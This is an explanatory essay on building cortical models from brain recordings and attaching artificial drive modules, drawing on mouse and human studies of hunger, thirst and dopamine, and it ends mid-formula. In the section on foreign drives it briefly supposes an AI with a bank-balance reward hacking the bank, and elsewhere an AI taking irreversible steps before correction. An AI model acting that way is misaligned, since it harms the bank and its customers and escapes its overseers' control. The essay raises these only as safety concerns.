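# Giving new drives to a brain model trained on human cortical recordings

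## Cortex, drives and models trained on brain recordings

People depend on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to recognise objects, follow speech, remember the layout of a town and plan an afternoon. Neuroscientists have begun to train artificial neural networks to predict cortical activity, neuron by neuron in mice and much more coarsely in people. If this work one day produced a model of the whole human cortex that could reason and act, the model would reproduce the part of the brain that holds much of a person's knowledge. It would probably not reproduce the deeper parts that make a person hungry, lonely, frightened or pleased, and its builders would have to decide what to put in their place.

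A woman who has missed lunch is walking home past a bakery. Her hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors hormones and nutrients in her blood, and some of its cells have been growing more active for hours. Her brainstem, the stalk between brain and spinal cord, keeps her breathing and awake and will coordinate swallowing if she eats. She uses her cortex to recognise the shopfront and remember that it closes at six. The striatum, a large group of cells beneath the cortex, receives signals from almost all of it and helps determine whether she goes in. Small clusters of cells also release chemicals called neuromodulators over wide areas of the brain, where they alter how strongly other neurons respond and how readily connections change. Dopamine is the neuromodulator that researchers have tied most closely to reward. Many of the cells that release it, at the top of the brainstem, fire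 more when things turn out better than predicted and less when they turn out worse.

The woman's hunger is a *drive*: an internal signal that makes some outcomes rewarding and others aversive. *Reward* is the signal that follows when she bites into a roll. Its size depends on the drive, so the same roll after a heavy dinner would produce much less. *Learned value* is the value something gains from past reward. If the roll was better than she expected, the burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that led her inside, and a week later the street corner appeals to her before she has smelled anything. The corner got its value from what her hunger once made rewarding there, and it may keep some of that value even when she isn't hungry.

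### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, divides the brain along roughly this line. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research sets out the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The cortex belongs to a *learning subsystem*, together with the striatum, the cerebellum and the hippocampus (on which memory for events and places depends). It does little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will go. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has fixed most of its circuitry, and it supplies the reflexes, rewards and other signals that direct the learning. On this view, squirrels and people have cortex built in much the same way, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to deceive one another largely because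 their steering subsystems reward different things.

No genome could wire the hypothalamus to the concept of a bakery, because the concept forms during one person's life, in cells that nothing could specify beforehand. Byrnes proposes circuits, probably in and around the striatum, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict, from activity in the learning subsystem, one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps or start a flight from a predator. Once the sight of the bakery reliably predicts food, the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction, although it still has no representation of bakeries. These circuits are a conjecture, but any account of innate drives has to explain how those drives become linked to learned ideas, such as a colleague's respect.

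The most concrete evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. Recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they express, found the greatest variety in deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of the same types repeated. Many anatomists had expected the cortex to be at least as varied as anywhere else; Richard Masland, who studied the retina, thought it might contain as many as 1,000 types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that builds on the atlases, describes the pattern with a pair of power laws. The number of types in a region grows roughly as N^b, where N is its number of neurons. In the learning subsystem b is below 1, so a larger region contains mostly more copies of the same types, while in the steering subsystem b is above 1, so the number of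 types grows faster than the number of neurons.

The preprint's explanation is that each innate behaviour needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that contracts dozens of head muscles in sequence and adjusts to breathing to keep food out of the airway. Drives seem to have dedicated circuitry too. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of steering cells can cause thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. This circuitry is not entirely fixed, since puberty, body fat and social rank change the relative strength of drives.

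This is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great deal of inherited, specialised machinery, but weaker evidence about the cortex. Two regions could have the same cell types and still be wired differently from birth, which an atlas of cell types would not show. The preprint reports modest differences between cortical areas, mostly in the proportions of cells, and treats them as adjusted settings of one general learning algorithm. A sceptic could take the same differences as signs that the cortex is prepared from birth for certain inputs. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" and allows that cortical ability comes partly from preexisting architecture. The more structure the cortex inherits, the more closely a substitute for the steering subsystem may have to resemble the original.

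### How researchers build a model from recordings

A *recording-trained cortical model* is a network fitted to predict measured brain activity. It differs from a wiring-map model, which researchers build by tracing the connections between neurons in dead tissue and simulating the activity those connections would produce.

The clearest worked example comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed videos to awake mice while recording the visual cortex with calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow more brightly under a microscope. They also tracked each mouse's running, gaze and pupil size. Their network takes the video and these measurements as input. One module computes how the screen looked from the mouse's position, and another estimates the animal's behavioural state from its running and pupil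 size. A large core combines the two, and a readout converts the core's output into a predicted response for each neuron. Training adjusts all four parts together until the predictions come close to the recordings. The model therefore receives alertness as a measured input and does not generate it.

Wang and colleagues test the network on videos that were not in its training data and correlate its predictions with the recorded responses. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same clip is shown, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. The researchers therefore divide the measured correlation by an estimate of the highest one any model could reach. A normalised score of 1 would mean that the model had captured everything predictable in the responses.

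Researchers trained a core on data from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the surrounding modules to new animals. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the median score passed 0.65, whereas networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The frozen core also helped to predict responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although they had trained it only on natural videos. So a learned cortical core can work with new inputs and outputs, at least in the visual system. However, the new inputs carried the same sort of information as the old ones, and a new drive might carry a different sort.

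A high score also doesn't show how a network reaches its predictions. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined this mouse network and called it a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several designs and found that accuracy did not fully describe what the networks represent internally.

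### Which brains the models cover

The mouse visual cortex has had by far the most attention. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, used recordings of more than 2.3 million of its neurons, from 73 animals. They hid parts of the data and trained a network to fill in the next second of activity, the responses of other neurons or the mouse's behaviour. Given the video and the preceding second of activity, their best versions reached a correlation of 0.34 with single trials. (They did not correct for noise, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.65 above.) Enlarging the network past 80 million parameters barely improved its predictions, while adding recordings kept improving them, so even models of one sensory region of a mouse are limited by the amount of data.

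Models of monkey cortex are smaller. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) models 438 neurons from one visual area and 205 from another, after excluding every neuron whose predicted responses correlated at 0.4 or below with its average recorded responses. The larval zebrafish is an exception because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons, so recordings can span its whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons across one fish's brain. The network predicts activity from earlier activity and includes no model of the fish's body or of what it saw.

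In people, researchers can record the whole brain coarsely or a few cells in detail. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that peak about five seconds after a stimulus, and each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained their model, TRIBE v2, on about 450 hours of these scans from 25 volunteers who watched videos or listened to stories. Existing AI models first turn the video, sound and words into numerical features, which the trained network uses to predict responses at 20,484 points on the cortical surface. On the least noisy of four further datasets, the predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical volunteer's own scan.

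That is impressive for a group average, but the model is still far from a working cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model it as producing behaviour. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that their evaluation also left out some basic organisation, including the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) observes that such models do not directly explain how receptors or anatomical connections generate the activity the models predict.

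Electrodes can record single human neurons, but only in surgical patients and participants in implant trials. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study that isolated 596 neurons across eight patients, up to about 100 of them at once, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. The human cortex has around 16 billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the full human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible. A human-scale model that thinks and acts is therefore hypothetical, and it would have to work at a coarser resolution or fill the gaps with other kinds of data. The closest thing to a plan is the "embodied digital twin" that Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a network that is trained on both brain activity and behaviour and then runs a simulated body.

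### Why the drives would probably be missing

Depth is part of the reason. In the mouse, scattered light restricts cellular imaging to roughly the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, and the hypothalamus lies at the bottom. Electrodes go deeper. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a consortium that made 547 probe insertions in mice and reached 267 brain areas, some of them in the midbrain and hindbrain. But probes sample sparsely, which is probably a bigger problem in the steering subsystem than in the cortex. Willeke and colleagues found that 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough for a strong model of visual cortex, and they suspect this is because the neural code is redundant. Missing cells is riskier in the hypothalamus. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports that the vast majority of steering cell types are exceedingly rare, so a recording that missed a few thousand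 cells might miss a whole drive.

Human scans blur such small populations together. TRIBE v2 predicts eight regions below the cortex, including the amygdala and the main parts of the striatum, but not the hypothalamus or the brainstem. Its scores for these eight regions are two to three times lower than in the cortex. Brain chemistry is even harder to measure. Sensors exist for dopamine, serotonin and a handful of the small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, whereas surveys of the mouse brain have identified between 500 and 850 peptides.

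Routine data cleaning may also remove signs of motivation. d'Ascoli and colleagues rescaled each scanning session to a common baseline and subtracted slow drifts, because a network can exploit drifts to inflate its score. If a volunteer's hunger steadily raised or lowered activity for an hour, it would look much like a drift. Motivation could still leave traces in how the cortex responds to particular things, but learning those traces is different from having the mechanisms that produce motivation.

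### Two ways to supply new drives

A builder could fill the gap with a *drive module*, a biological or programmed component that computes drives and sends reward and state signals to the rest of the system. It might imitate human hunger and sociability, or it might reward something no human has ever wanted, a possibility that also comes up in arguments about safety. Either way, the cortical model would have a *drive history*, meaning the drives that were active while the recorded people learned and the experiences those drives led them to seek. The woman outside the bakery knows its closing time because she has been hungry on that street before. Would a cortex that learned under one set of drives work properly with another?

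In *post hoc attachment*, the builder connects the drive module to a cortical model that has already done most of its learning. In *joint developmental training*, the module is active from an early stage, and the cortical model does most of its learning under the module's influence. No one appears to have tried either on a human-scale model. Post hoc attachment keeps the knowledge gained from the recordings, along with whatever habits and preferences come with it. Joint developmental training would let knowledge and drives develop together, but it gives up much of the advantage of starting from recordings. Nobody has recordings of a human brain that grew up with the new drives, so the model would have to learn most of what it knows from its own experience.

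## What it would mean for the new drives to fit

Suppose a builder connects a hunger module to a cortical model that runs a simulated body, and the body walks past food without eating. The module's signals may have no useful effect on the cortical model, or the module may be unable to detect the food. The cortical model may represent food too poorly to find it. Or the hunger signal may arrive and the system may recognise the food, but still pursue something the recorded people used to enjoy. These faults need different repairs, so this section distinguishes three senses in which the parts could fit.

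*Signal fit* means that the module's output changes what the cortical model does or learns in the way the designer intended, and that the cortical model's activity gives the module enough information to detect when something it should reward or punish is happening or about to happen. *Knowledge fit* means that the cortical model's activity distinguishes the things the new drives reward or punish from other things, and that the model can predict what leads to them. *Value fit* means that learned preferences, habits and plans come to follow the new drives, so that choices shift when a drive makes an outcome more or less rewarding.

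Value fit requires more than agreement at a single moment. A model trained on recordings from people who liked company might seek company even with its sociability module disconnected.

### One kind of fit without the others

Optogenetics is the closest analogue to adding an artificial module to a finished brain. Researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activate them through an optical fibre. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use this stimulation as a cue in an alternation task. Stimulating some groups of cells was also rewarding, and the mice would press a lever to get it. Stimulating inhibitory cells in the prefrontal cortex was not rewarding, yet those mice did just as well at the cue task. A new hunger signal might similarly inform the cortical model without motivating it, so that the model would take the signal into account but otherwise plan as before.

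A signal that works as a reward in one setting can fail in another. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that a short burst of light to dopamine neurons kept mice poking their noses into a port. But in a task where the mice had learned to choose between routes to a natural reward, the same burst did not reproduce the effect that natural rewards had on their choices. A builder who ran only the nose-poking test would have concluded that the reward signal worked.

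Byrnes gives an example of knowledge fit alone in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026). He describes high-functioning sociopaths who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but have no motivation to act on the answers. He has a couple of acquaintances in mind, not a clinical sample. Such a person's cortex represents everything that a drive for fairness would reward, but the drive itself is weak or absent, so there is no signal for the person's values to follow.

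Value fit is less independent, though it needs surprisingly little. In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, mice explored a circular arena in which three unmarked spots triggered half a second of dopamine stimulation, but never at the same spot twice in a row. Over repeated sessions, the mice took shorter paths between the spots, reached higher speeds and earned more stimulation. The apparatus tracked each mouse's position but did not measure what its brain represented, so signals went only from the apparatus to the brain. The mice also didn't know at first which spots mattered. They did need the stimulation, and value fit will probably always need some signal from the drive to the brain, since preferences can't follow a drive that has no effect on them.

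A reward signal is still only part of a drive. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. They learned readily and changed their rate of pressing when the number of presses required changed. But their pressing did not fall off the way pressing for food does as an animal fills up. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that continued to self-stimulate even when the stimulation came with a foot shock. A drive module would have to supply this missing regulation by computing when a reward should shrink and how much it should count against pain or fatigue.

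### How a module could learn to read the cortex

A programmer can easily send a number to a cortical model, whatever its effect, but getting information back is harder. The cortex stores concepts in unlabeled patterns of activity, so a module has to learn which patterns mean food, danger or a friend. Byrnes's Thought Assessors, learned circuits that link cortical patterns to innate drives, are the most detailed proposal for how a brain might do this.

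*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), also by Byrnes, describes the basic unit as a *short-term predictor* with a context, an output and a supervisor. The context, x, is a broad sample of activity from the cortex and elsewhere. The output is a guess, y = f(x, w), where w stands for the strengths of the predictor's connections. The supervisor is a signal, s, from the steering subsystem that supplies the right answer a moment later. Learning adjusts w to make the error, s − y, smaller next time.

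In a fear of spiders, a brainstem circuit responds to small things that skitter. The circuit is crude, so it fires at a centipede and misses a venomous spider that is sitting still. When it fires, it makes the person jittery and sends the supervisor signal to a predictor. The cortical patterns active at that moment, for the shape of the legs, the web and the corner of the cellar, gain influence over the predictor's output. After some experience, the output rises when a friend mentions a spider behind the chair. The brainstem has no direct evidence of that spider, so it relies on the prediction, which is enough to set off the jitters. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". When the brainstem has its own evidence, it can override the prediction.

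If the person was daydreaming about a holiday when the spider ran out, the predictor would wrongly associate the jitters with the holiday. Byrnes answers that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in view. If that's right, the two directions of signal fit depend on each other, because a module that can't redirect the cortical model's attention will learn to read the wrong patterns.

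Some concepts are harder for a module to learn than others. It could learn about food from a taste sensor and a measure of stored energy, which register when it has eaten, but there is no such sensor for friendship. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and touch switch on a flag in the steering subsystem that means roughly "another person", and that predictors extend the flag to people who are absent. In a further step, he proposes, the cortex briefly stops attending to the body's own sensations, so that the steering subsystem can take any feeling represented in the cortex as the other person's. He is confident about the detectors and predictors but less so about this last step, which a copy of human sympathy would need most.

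Songbirds provide some evidence that reward circuits use learned content. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the reward depends on the song that particular bird learned. This fits Byrnes's account, though other circuits could produce the same result.

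According to Byrnes, most of these predictors lie outside the cortex, so a model of the cortex alone would lack them. Engineers would have to train new ones by giving the module crude detectors of its own and exposing the system to real or simulated food, danger and people. They would have an advantage over a genome, because the concepts would already exist when they added the module. They could search the cortical model for the patterns that accompany food and connect them directly to the module. If the model kept learning, those patterns might drift, and the connections would have to change with them.

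### Copied, edited and foreign drives

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a future brain-like AI as having a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers can put whatever they want. A builder might fill the slot with a faithful copy of human drives, an edited human set, or drives foreign to any human. *Two subsystems* sorts what a steering subsystem could contain into three categories. Category A is whatever the subsystem must do for general intelligence to develop at all. Byrnes tentatively includes curiosity, a pull towards human speech and activity, and some help in setting up the learning system's architecture. Category B is everything else in a typical person's steering subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the social instincts. Category C is every other possibility, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.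 A faithful copy would contain A and B, an edited set would alter B, and a foreign set would draw on C and probably keep some of A.

Category A should cause the fewest problems for post hoc attachment. Byrnes thinks a system needs innate curiosity early on but could probably do without it later, because by then it has learned that looking for information is useful. The recorded people did their exploring as children, and a model of their adult cortex might inherit the results. Joint developmental training starts without those results. A curious learner with nothing to direct it might, in Byrnes's example, find deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people altogether.

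The main difficulty for a faithful copy of category B is signal fit. The cortical model would already represent food, pain and friends, and its habits would have formed under much the same drives. But nobody knows how most of these drives work in enough detail to copy them. Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, thinks a realistic hope may be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. A copy based on that partial understanding would unintentionally be an edited set of drives.

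Deliberately editing the drives makes value fit harder to achieve. Byrnes believes that the social instincts are at least partly modular, so a designer could turn down schadenfreude, the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes, and turn up compassion. He expects side-effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". In his 2024 sketch, compassion for friends, spite towards enemies and the wish to be liked all come from a single circuit, so changing one could change the others. Even an edit without side-effects would leave a cortex that had learned under the old drives. Someone who has competed for status for thirty years has skills, friendships and daily routines that grew out of the competition, and removing the drive would not remove those.

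How well a foreign drive fits depends on the drive. A drive to raise a bank balance would be easy in two respects, because a model of adult cortex would represent money well and the module could read the balance from the bank without using the cortex. Value fit would probably be the difficulty, because the recorded people mostly wanted money for what it would buy. For a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, the problem is signal fit, because the module would have to work out from cortical patterns what the supervisor wants. Byrnes says that no one knows how to build this drive. For a drive to seek out magnetic fields, the first problem would be knowledge, because people can't sense them. Byrnes expects developers to choose category C by default because such drives are easy to code. He thinks this is dangerous because a capable system could raise the bank balance by hacking the bank.

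### The case against attaching drives late

The pessimistic argument about post hoc attachment has four premises and a conclusion, and a reasonable person could deny any of them.

1. *Recordings of human cortex carry the motivation of the people recorded.* The computer scientist and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins holds that the neocortex learns a model of the world which in itself has no goals or values. Byrnes agrees that all motivation comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. He points to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of each game: if its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever. On this view the recordings contain facts about what people want, but no wanting. A defender of the premise could reply that nobody records a cortex by itself, because each volunteer's hypothalamus and brainstem are at work throughout the session.

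2. *A model trained to predict those recordings takes the motivation over.* Language models offer some support, since training them to predict human text makes them behave in humanlike ways. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". But a nurse can predict when a patient will ask for water without becoming thirsty. A network could likewise represent thirst as a fact about the volunteer, and reach accurate predictions by a different route from the one that produced the activity.

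3. *Some learned values do not follow a change of drive.* Against this stands a well-known experiment in which rats, deprived of salt for the first time, went eagerly to a cue for an intensely salty taste that they had previously avoided. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes sets it beside experiments on incentive learning, where animals must experience an outcome in the new state of need before they act on its new worth. If the salt result is the general rule, a new module could change the value of old knowledge at once.

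4. *Late attachment misses developmental windows.* *Two paths forward* contains the best reply. A system that never stops learning should settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and its surroundings, much as grown children in a distant city drop the ways their parents taught them. Byrnes therefore recommends, as a first approximation, mostly forgetting about the childhood environment. In software, moreover, plasticity is a setting that the builder can raise. Byrnes goes on to qualify his own advice, noting that people from radically different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and that an AI might take irreversible steps before later learning had corrected it.

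5. *Therefore the late drives and the learned cortex will not fit.* This claims too much even if every premise is true. The premises about motivation threaten value fit, and the one about windows mainly threatens signal fit, but none of them gives much reason to expect that the knowledge will be missing. Values that lag behind a new drive may also catch up, as the mice in the arena learned to seek out spots that had never mattered to them before. To reach the conclusion, a pessimist also has to show that later learning could not repair the mismatch, or could do so only by erasing the knowledge that made the recordings worth using.

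## Where human motivation appears in cortical and striatal recordings

The pessimist's first premise, that recordings of cortex carry the motivation of the people recorded, is the easiest to test. Researchers can keep a mouse short of water, record its brain while it drinks its fill, and see what changes. But by the time the mouse is no longer thirsty and values water less, it has also stopped licking, so researchers could mistake a neuron that tracks tongue movements for one that tracks thirst.

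A recording carries motivation, in the premise's sense, if someone could tell from the recording alone how thirsty the animal was or how much it valued the water. Cortical recordings could carry a lot of motivation in this sense even if Hawkins and Byrnes are right that all wanting originates outside the cortex.

### Thirst across the mouse brain

For *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), Allen, Chen and colleagues trained 21 thirsty mice to lick a spout after an odour that signalled water and to ignore another odour. A typical mouse worked for more than 200 trials until it had drunk enough, then didn't respond for several dozen more. The researchers recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions over 87 sessions.

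In a thirsty mouse, the water odour set off activity that began in the olfactory regions after about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region by about 300, long before the first lick. In a mouse that was no longer thirsty, the response was smaller and soon faded. Allen and colleagues also trained decoders, statistical classifiers that predict from neural activity what an animal smelled or how thirsty it was. When the mice were no longer thirsty, the decoders could still tell the odours apart using activity in the olfactory regions, but did little better than chance using activity in much of the rest of the brain.

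Thirst was also visible before any odour arrived. In the second or so before each trial, 35% of the neurons fired at a rate that correlated with how full the mouse was. The researchers treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, where each coordinate was a neuron's firing rate. They found the direction in that space that best separated thirsty from full and called it the State mode. It lay at more than 80 degrees to the directions that captured the odour and the behaviour, so it was nearly independent of both. Activity along it stayed high throughout a thirsty mouse's trials, whichever odour came, and had dropped about halfway by the time the mouse was close to full.

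The 35% might include neurons whose firing drifted for some unrelated reason, because a mouse goes from thirsty to full only once in a session. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a further experiment on seven mice. Once the animals were full, the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that senses the concentration of the blood. The mice started working for water again, responding to 94% of water odours (against 97% when naturally thirsty), and stopped when the light stopped. Unrelated drift would not reverse when the light came on, but 67% of the neurons that had slowed their firing as the mice filled up now fired faster, and 71% of those that had sped up now fired more slowly.

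A small group of cells deep in the brain can alter activity nearly everywhere, including in the cortex. Allen and colleagues do not establish how much of this activity the behaviour needs, or whether the State mode represents thirst or a general arousal that hunger would also produce.

### Switching hunger and thirst on

The hypothalamus contains a group of cells for hunger, the AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make. The review *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes experiments in which activating these neurons made fed mice eat within minutes, about as much as mice that had fasted overnight, while destroying them in adult mice stopped the animals from eating. The signal does not have to be present during the meal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated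 the cells briefly before food became available, and the mice ate intensely after the stimulation had ended.

Artificial thirst can be just as strong. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, mice pressed a lever for water faster at higher stimulation frequencies. They also pressed a lever to pause the stimulation, so they evidently found it unpleasant.

These experiments look like post hoc attachment on a small scale. Turning on a drive signal in an adult brain makes the animal immediately use what it has learned. But the mice had experienced hunger and thirst throughout their lives, so the signal was familiar and only its timing was unusual. A drive the brain had never received would be a harder test.

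The insular cortex, at the side of the brain, receives signals from the gut and other organs. *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex* (2017), by Yoav Livneh and colleagues, describes a way to image its cells through a tiny prism. The researchers trained mice to recognise pictures that predicted food. According to Lab Manager's *Scientists Reveal a Key Link between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings*, the pictures activated a group of insular neurons in hungry mice but not in full ones. When the researchers switched on the AgRP neurons of full mice, the pictures activated those insular neurons again and the mice resumed seeking food.

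Even so, the insular cortex had not returned to its hungry state. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, examined its ongoing activity as well as its responses to cues. In natural hunger and thirst, the ongoing activity followed the body's gradual return to balance. During artificial hunger or thirst, the mice worked for food or water, but their ongoing activity still matched that of a sated animal. In naturally hungry or thirsty mice, a food or water cue briefly shifted the activity towards the pattern that would follow eating or drinking, which Livneh and colleagues interpret as a prediction of the body's future state.

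Allen and colleagues got a different result in the part of the insula they recorded, where the decoder classified stimulated mice as thirsty. They had only two recordings there, from a different subdivision, so the two studies may not contradict each other. In the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial areas, near the midline, they did find the pattern Livneh's group describes. Activity there still resembled that of a sated mouse during stimulation, though this rests on one to three recordings per region. They suggest that these areas may receive signals from the gut, or information about how much the animal has recently drunk.

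Hunger therefore reaches the cortex by more than one route. A drive module that imitated only the AgRP neurons would make a cortical model seek food while its insular activity still corresponded to a full stomach. The module might have to imitate the gut as well. The stimulated mice still went for the food, so the mismatch doesn't prevent food seeking, at least over a short experiment.

Hunger affects the striatum less directly. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum. The average dopamine level did not rise when no food was present, so a measurement taken then would show little sign of hunger. Activating the neurons made the dopamine response to food much larger and the response to cocaine smaller.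 The response to chocolate-flavoured pellets was modest the first time and much larger on a later day.

### What hunger and thirst have in common

In *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex*, Talpir and Livneh (2024) reduced the activity of the insular population in each half-second to a point in six dimensions, grouped the points into clusters (nearly always seven), and described each trial as a sequence of clusters. Trials in which a mouse correctly licked for a reward repeatedly went through the same two or three clusters. This is encouraging because a new drive would have nothing to connect to if every drive had its own separate code in the cortex.

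Cluster labels are arbitrary in each animal, so Talpir and Livneh matched clusters between mice by how often one followed another. A decoder trained on thirsty mice working for water could then identify the rewarded trials of hungry mice working for liquid food with 67% accuracy (chance was 12 to 15%). Decoding worked equally well after the researchers artificially induced hunger or thirst.

The sequence seems to reflect anticipation of a reward that the animal is working for, whatever the reward is. It isn't a by-product of licking, because it was largely absent when mice licked up food freely with no cues or task. But it tended to appear when they licked by mistake after a cue that predicted no reward, particularly when the licking resembled licking on rewarded trials.

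Activity in visual areas, by contrast, mostly followed the pictures, with or without a reward, and a decoder trained on it reached only 11%. The visual recordings came from hungry mice, so they can't show whether visual sequences carry over from thirst to hunger. The comparison still suggests that the shared pattern is limited to certain regions.

A common pattern for anticipation doesn't explain how an animal with two needs settles on one goal. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water, hundreds of times in a row. The mice chose food many times running, switched abruptly to water, and later switched back. When the two needs were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. Their previous choice predicted the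 next one better than their needs did.

Before the odour that opened each trial, the firing rates of about 20% of the neurons predicted which reward the mouse would pick. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons in mice that were only hungry, the mice often but not always switched to water, and they kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. Neural recordings therefore carry information about a current goal as well as a current need, and the goal can persist for a while after the need changes. If a builder reduces a drive to zero and the old behaviour continues for a while, that does not prove that the cortex had stored the old drive.

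Some evidence of motivation may also lie in how activity in different brain regions is related. Machado, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation-dependent communication between cortex and brainstem*, recorded the secondary motor cortex together with the part of the lower brainstem that controls licking. Their mice made one kind of lick to trigger the water and another to drink it, and the first kind dropped off much faster as the mice drank their fill. Activity in the two regions was more strongly correlated during the licks that triggered water, and optogenetic experiments confirmed that the link was causal. Recordings from the cortex alone would capture only one side of this relationship.

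### Scans of hungry and thirsty people

Human studies point to many of the same brain regions. *Gating of visual processing by physiological need* (Burgess, Livneh and colleagues, 2017) reviews scans in which hunger strengthened responses to pictures of food, but not to other pictures, in association cortex and the amygdala. *Modulation of neural fMRI responses to visual food cues* summarises other studies that add the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In one, the orbitofrontal response grew with the length of the fast, from one hour to sixteen. Hunger itself raises the signal in the hypothalamus, anterior cingulate cortex, insula and hippocampus, according to the review *The Role of the Human Hypothalamus in Food Intake Networks*.

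*From Thirst to Satiety* identifies part of the cingulate cortex and the right posterior insula as areas whose activity tracks the declining appeal of water as people drink. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* traces a path from the median preoptic nucleus, a relay for thirst signals in the hypothalamus, through several large cortical networks to the intention to drink. This path comes from a statistical analysis of correlations, and nobody stimulated the nucleus, so it is much weaker evidence of cause than the mouse experiments.

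It is unclear whether people have a common code for wanting, as the insular sequences in mice might suggest. In *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses*, Chen and Wang (2026) scanned ten volunteers after an 18-hour fast and again after a buffet, and asked how much they wanted various foods. In a separate session, two or three hours after a normal meal, the same people judged how much they wanted to own an object, take part in an event or be the person in a picture. Foods that became more desirable with hunger produced a stronger response in the left orbitofrontal cortex, among other places. Both kinds of wanting involved the middle of the frontal lobe. Formal tests found no robust overlap between them, but could easily have missed one with only ten volunteers.

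The main limitation is that a scan blends the activity of many cells, and a larger sample would not remove it. In Allen and colleagues' mice, 3,811 neurons fired faster as the animals quenched their thirst and 4,584 fired more slowly. Some regions showed a net change, but much of the remaining change would cancel out in a blended signal. Thirst could therefore alter the human cortex as thoroughly as it does a mouse's without a scanner detecting most of the change.

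Chen and Wang also filtered out fluctuations slower than about two minutes. Like the drift correction for TRIBE v2, this would remove most of a gradual rise in hunger. The recording of a volunteer who skipped breakfast might contain almost no usable trace of hunger during a film about glaciers, but a clear one during a cooking programme.

Electrodes in surgical patients can record neighbouring cells separately, so the signal from a cell that starts firing faster isn't blended with that from a neighbour that starts firing more slowly. But sessions as short as those Zanichelli and colleagues describe are better suited to studying value than need, because a patient can judge dozens of snacks in 15 minutes but can't go from starving to full.

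### Do striatal neurons store the value of actions?

Experimenters can control thirst with a water bottle, but they have to infer learned value from an animal's choices. The usual method assumes that a rat choosing between left and right keeps an *action value*, Q, for each side, which estimates the reward it can expect there. After each choice, the value of the chosen side changes to

Q + α(R − Q),

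where R is 1 if the rat got a reward and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The rat then goes left with probability

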